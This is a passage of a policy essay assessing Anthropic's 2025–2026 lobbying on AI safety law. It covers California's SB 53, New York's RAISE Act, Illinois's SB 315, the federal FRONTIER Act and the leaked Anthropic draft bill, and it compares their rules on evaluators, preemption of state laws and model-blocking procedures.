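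The stakes justify Anthropic's effort against the proposed ban. It would have prevented California from enforcing SB 53 and left only Congress able to act before 2035. Amodei had told Newsom in 2024 that he doubted Congress would act in time. A company that wanted any binding rules soon had to defeat the ban first, even if that left it less time to argue for stronger ones. Many other organizations also opposed the ban, so Anthropic was not solely responsible for its defeat.

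The 99–1 vote is mixed evidence about what was feasible. The fact that the ban reached the Senate floor shows how hostile parts of Washington were to even mild AI rules. But when senators had to vote, nearly all of them, in both parties, refused to leave AI unregulated for a decade. They might still have opposed testing requirements or a power to block models, because a senator can defend the right of states to pass laws without wanting Congress to pass one.

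The attempts continued in December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the debate shifted to how much state law a federal safety law should override, and Anthropic itself was criticized for seeking to override too much. Amodei conceded in his December post that the preemption clauses in the company's leaked draft bill had been too broad, according to 凤凰网.

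### Did modest requests protect Anthropic from attack?

If asking for too much damages a company's credibility, a modest request should preserve it. The best-known test came in October 2025, when Clark published his essay calling for disclosure. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" and of hurting startups with exaggerated warnings. The Decoder reported that the criticism centered on the company's support for SB 53, a disclosure law. Sacks also wrote that Anthropic had an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

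The charge of capture is that a company wants rules because its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. That charge fits SB 53 poorly because the law has a revenue cutoff. In September, Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". The accusation came about five weeks later.

Amodei replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Much of the rest stressed how much the company agreed with the administration. He cited a $200 million defense agreement and Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, and described the fight over the proposed ban on state AI laws as respectful disagreement with "a single proposed amendment".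 He still supported SB 53, saying that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

Axios reported that Sacks also called Amodei's five-principle plan of November 2026 "regulatory capture". Opponents had made the same accusation against SB 1047 in 2024, even though OpenAI, Google and Meta were fighting that bill. Critics also made it against a disclosure law that exempted small companies. Amodei's plan was far stronger than the bill or the law, but all three drew the same accusation, so Anthropic gained nothing with these critics by asking for less.

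Sacks was never the most likely person to be won over, though, and modest requests may have worked better on people who were undecided. Newsom signed SB 53. Wiener, who had reason to resent Anthropic's part in weakening his first bill, called the company "a courageous and steadfast champion for innovating safely and responsibly". Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the stronger November plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that the size of a request matters to some audiences, even if it didn't matter to Sacks.

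### When a small request makes a grave warning look insincere

Asking for little also hurts a company's credibility. Most lawmakers cannot judge whether a 25% chance of disaster is a reasonable estimate, but they can see how little the person giving it wants done. Opponents of regulation can then dismiss the warning as marketing, and people who believe it begin to doubt the company's motives.

Anthropic could have limited this downside by saying that it wanted more than it was asking for, and it sometimes did, as when Amodei told KQED that SB 53 could go further. But the company also criticized the substance of the stronger alternative. Its endorsement of SB 53 referred to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". A legislator who read that would have had no reason to think that Anthropic privately wanted a tougher law and was only being realistic.

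By late 2026, Anthropic's light-touch policy had hurt its standing among people who shared its fears. When its draft federal bill leaked in October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab", was now on the defensive. Mowshowitz took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would be roughly content with a compromise he considered unacceptable.

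In his December post, Amodei acknowledged that opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had criticized Anthropic's pragmatic approach. He was writing to someone whose goals he believed he shared, a week after publishing his five principles, and he still had to insist that Anthropic would support what it had said it would.

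## Have the first rules led to stronger ones?

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier AI, and a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further. Stronger rules have followed weaker ones, roughly as Anthropic's defenders predicted. It is harder to tell whether the early laws helped cause the later ones, because AI and its politics changed sharply in the same months.

### From California to Massachusetts

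SB 53 was weaker when it passed than Anthropic had wanted. In his December 2026 post, which 凤凰网 translated, Amodei said that Anthropic had earlier drafted a stronger version, which became one of the inputs to the bill. Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one large AI company besides Anthropic would support the bill or stay neutral. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. This matters because a disclosure law relies on employees to reveal that a company is ignoring its published plan.

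The law's early results were uneven. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* after about five months that Elon Musk's xAI had complied by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its precautions in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do. Bullock, the LawAI researcher Amodei was replying to in December, still thinks the light touch was a good choice for that law.

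New York's RAISE Act, which Anthropic supported, has nearly the same transparency rules. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to write further rules, which could in theory force companies to publish more. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise Californian software companies closely.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which also requires outside audits. The auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but the law gives no agency explicit power to define either. The AI company also pays its own auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible, and he blames the state's limited capacity more than the law's drafting. Anthropic backed this bill too. Amodei says the company played a key role in passing it, and he calls it the strongest such law in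 the country.

The Massachusetts proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies about the proposal. Amodei says Anthropic has pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana, and that passing SB 53 made this possible.

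This record counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wanted disclosure rules so that it wouldn't have to support stronger ones. It kept asking states for stronger rules, sometimes over its competitors' opposition. But the claim that SB 53 opened the way comes from Amodei, and a state could have taken up audits in 2026 for other reasons.

### Did the early laws cause the later ones?

Disclosure laws could make stronger rules easier to pass by giving lawmakers tested legal language or evidence about the risks. So far, they have been much better at providing the language than the evidence.

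In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which later led to the FRONTIER Act. Bullock found that some of the draft's transparency provisions were "lifted almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps SB 53's computing threshold and measure of catastrophic harm.

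State laws also gave the two sides something to trade. Obernolte had supported the 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws, then spent months looking for a Democrat who would join a bill overriding them. He got Trahan's support by accepting federal audits and incident reports. He would probably have had less reason to bargain if no state had passed a law that companies wanted Congress to override.

Clark had hoped that test results and incident reports would show lawmakers what to require, but this evidence has played a smaller part so far. Amodei and Bullock both explain why the politics changed in 2026, and neither credits a disclosure or incident report made under a state law. Bullock does use xAI's thin framework to argue that a federal agency should set a minimum quality for such documents, but that disclosure exposed a gap in the law and contained no new information about a dangerous model.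 SB 53 had been in force for only five months by June, and its reports may have had an influence that outsiders cannot see, because some of what companies report to California is confidential.

Bullock traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyber operations. Trahan wrote that Mythos had motivated her to support the bill. The White House had spent months dismissing such risks and trying to override state laws. It then issued an executive order for voluntary testing, led by the National Security Agency, of new models' cyber abilities. Senior officials even considered mandatory licensing like the Food and Drug Administration's system for medicines.

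On 12 June the administration went further and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model for everyone. Bullock took no position on whether the danger justified the order, but objected that officials had improvised it under laws written for other purposes and had denied the company due process.

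Amodei's explanation is compatible with Bullock's. Amodei says that progress in AI and a changed political environment persuaded Anthropic to move beyond transparency in mid-2026, and that nobody had pressured it. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) also points to "a summer of rogue AI incidents" and to warnings of disaster from AI company employees. He places these after the June draft and the introduction of the FRONTIER Act, so they may help explain why Anthropic asked for more in November but not why it changed course in June.

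The Mythos episode partly supports Clark's view that information moves policymakers to act. But developers were already announcing what their models could do before any law required them to. SB 53 more likely helped by providing wording that was ready when Congress became interested, which is part of what Clark meant by wanting a transparency regime in place before a crisis.

### The federal draft that leaked in October

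On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and that Congress should act on them. The draft bill is the hardest case for the political feasibility defense to explain, because a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, had been before the House since July.

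| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a license from the department |
| Blocking a model | The department must first persuade a federal court | The department issues an order, and courts review it afterwards |
| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides rules on the same three subjects |
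| Rule-making | No power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models | The department must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them yearly |

Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It judges whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The department must revoke an evaluator's license if models it has verified fall short, unless the evaluator had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

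Anthropic's draft has no such license. It would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bullock predicted, as he had for Illinois, that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Advanced AI Framework had anticipated this problem.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect when the developer receives it and last up to 45 days. In an emergency, the Secretary could issue one without warning. The developer could demand a hearing within the department but, except on constitutional grounds, could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order. That order would last 90 days and be renewable, and a judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise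 unlawful.

Anthropic's draft would keep the model available while the department made its case to a judge. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not direct the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

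Both bills use SB 53's figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, as the threshold for blocking a model. In California these figures only determine what a company has to write about, but in the federal bills they determine when the government may stop a model. An early law can hold later ones back in this way, because its wording contains compromises that later drafters copy.

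The two bills would override mostly the same state laws, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. But Anthropic's draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than it is today for a court to restrict a frontier model.

The draft combined this with federal rules that only Congress could change. A year earlier, when it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic had said that regulators should be able to update rules as needed. Hashim called the omission "indefensible" given that Clark had recently said full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

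Hashim did credit Anthropic's draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, failures to contain a model, and automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act would let the department raise the act's thresholds by regulation, so that it covered fewer developers, but not lower them. Like Anthropic's draft, it would limit the power of other parts of the government, including the president, to stop a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

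### Anthropic's replies

Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. He said the company would rewrite the preemption language to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also defended preemption partly on political grounds. He said some members of Congress had "deep reservations" about passing a bill that did not constrain regulation "at either the state or federal level", though he did not say they would refuse to vote for such a bill.

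His argument about blocking was on the merits. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should guard against its abuse, but the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He compared the draft's procedure to existing emergency rules on workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace safety law, a judge can order a dangerous activity to stop before the employer has received notice. Mowshowitz thought AI needed the same approach because some mistakes with frontier models cannot be undone.

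Anthropic had recent reason to fear abuse. In June, it lost access to its own market for Fable 5 through an improvised order. Hashim read the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. He quotes Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Anthropic could want strong safety rules in general and still fear the current administration, but that fear is a different reason for a weak bill from the one the feasibility defense gives.

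Amodei's reply in December differed from the spokesperson's in October. He said some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative language and he had told his team to go ahead. But the text was never meant as a full proposal or even a starting point for negotiations. He had not read it, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reports. He took responsibility for making the text look like a complete bill and for the overbroad preemption clauses.

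His account makes it plausible that the broad preemption resulted from carelessness. It is less convincing about the rest, because Anthropic had defended the text as policy that Congress should enact, and lawmakers who received it could not have known that the chief executive had not read it. Amodei also maintained that Anthropic's advocacy always matches its published proposals, which is hard to reconcile with the self-certified evaluators.

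He defended the court procedure separately, arguing that an agency free to block models may never have to develop a rigorous process and may approve more than it should, while an agency that has to justify its decisions to a court tends to be stricter. He may be right about unchecked agencies, but the FRONTIER Act also requires written findings and allows court review. The main difference between the two procedures is whether people can keep using the model during the dispute.

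### Could the FRONTIER Act have passed?

The feasibility defense could still explain the draft if the FRONTIER Act had no chance of passing, since a single willing member of Congress can introduce a bill even if it has no chance. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

There were good reasons to doubt it. Bullock expected opposition to the June draft from both parties, and noted that neither sponsor appeared to have party leaders' backing. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House Democrats' AI commission thought the draft did too little. The advocacy group ARI thought the July version was better but still needed critical changes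 (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

But the bill became stronger as it gained support. Bullock had complained that the June draft didn't make clear what would happen if a developer's safeguards were inadequate, and that it would override far too many state laws. The July bill added the emergency orders and limited preemption to three subjects, although it dropped the three-year limit on preemption reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It had six sponsors, three from each party, up from two for the June draft. That is far from a majority, but it shows that some Republicans would sponsor a bill with licensed evaluators and a power to block models.

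Anthropic's draft also included preemption, the provision Roy objected to, and would have preempted more than the FRONTIER Act did. Feasibility would explain the draft only if there were evidence that licensing evaluators, letting the department write rules or letting it act before going to court would have lost votes. Cimino's remark about members who want limits on federal regulation is some evidence of this, but he named no members and did not connect the remark to those provisions. Anthropic could also have endorsed the FRONTIER Act's stronger parts and asked the act's sponsors to add the security rules from Anthropic's draft. On the public evidence, fear of the executive branch explains the court procedure better than concern about votes does.

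### The November principles and the next Congress

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's five principles restored much of what the draft had left out, including licensed testers and a federal floor that states could exceed. In his December post, he promised that Anthropic would support state and federal bills or seek amendments, depending on how well the bills matched those principles.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that shares his fears, objected that the five principles fall short of what the risk requires. Lifland, one of its researchers, had estimated that the proposed waiting period would cause a delay of only about two months. If that is right, the waiting period, the most novel of the principles, would add little time for safety work unless the government lengthened it.

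Amodei's view that a pause is infeasible seems to depend partly on other countries. EconoTimes reported in December that he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major powers joined. This feasibility argument is about diplomacy and has little to do with what Congress would pass.

Even a strong law would take time to work. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules and existing developers a year to publish their safety frameworks. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those frameworks would be due in January 2028, after the year when Clark thinks AI might begin improving itself without human help. The emergency orders have no such delay written into them.

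The current Congress ends in January 2027, when control is due to change hands. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats who thought the June draft was too weak will have more say over the next version, and it will be harder to defend Anthropic by claiming that Congress will accept only modest rules. President Trump could still veto whatever Congress passes.
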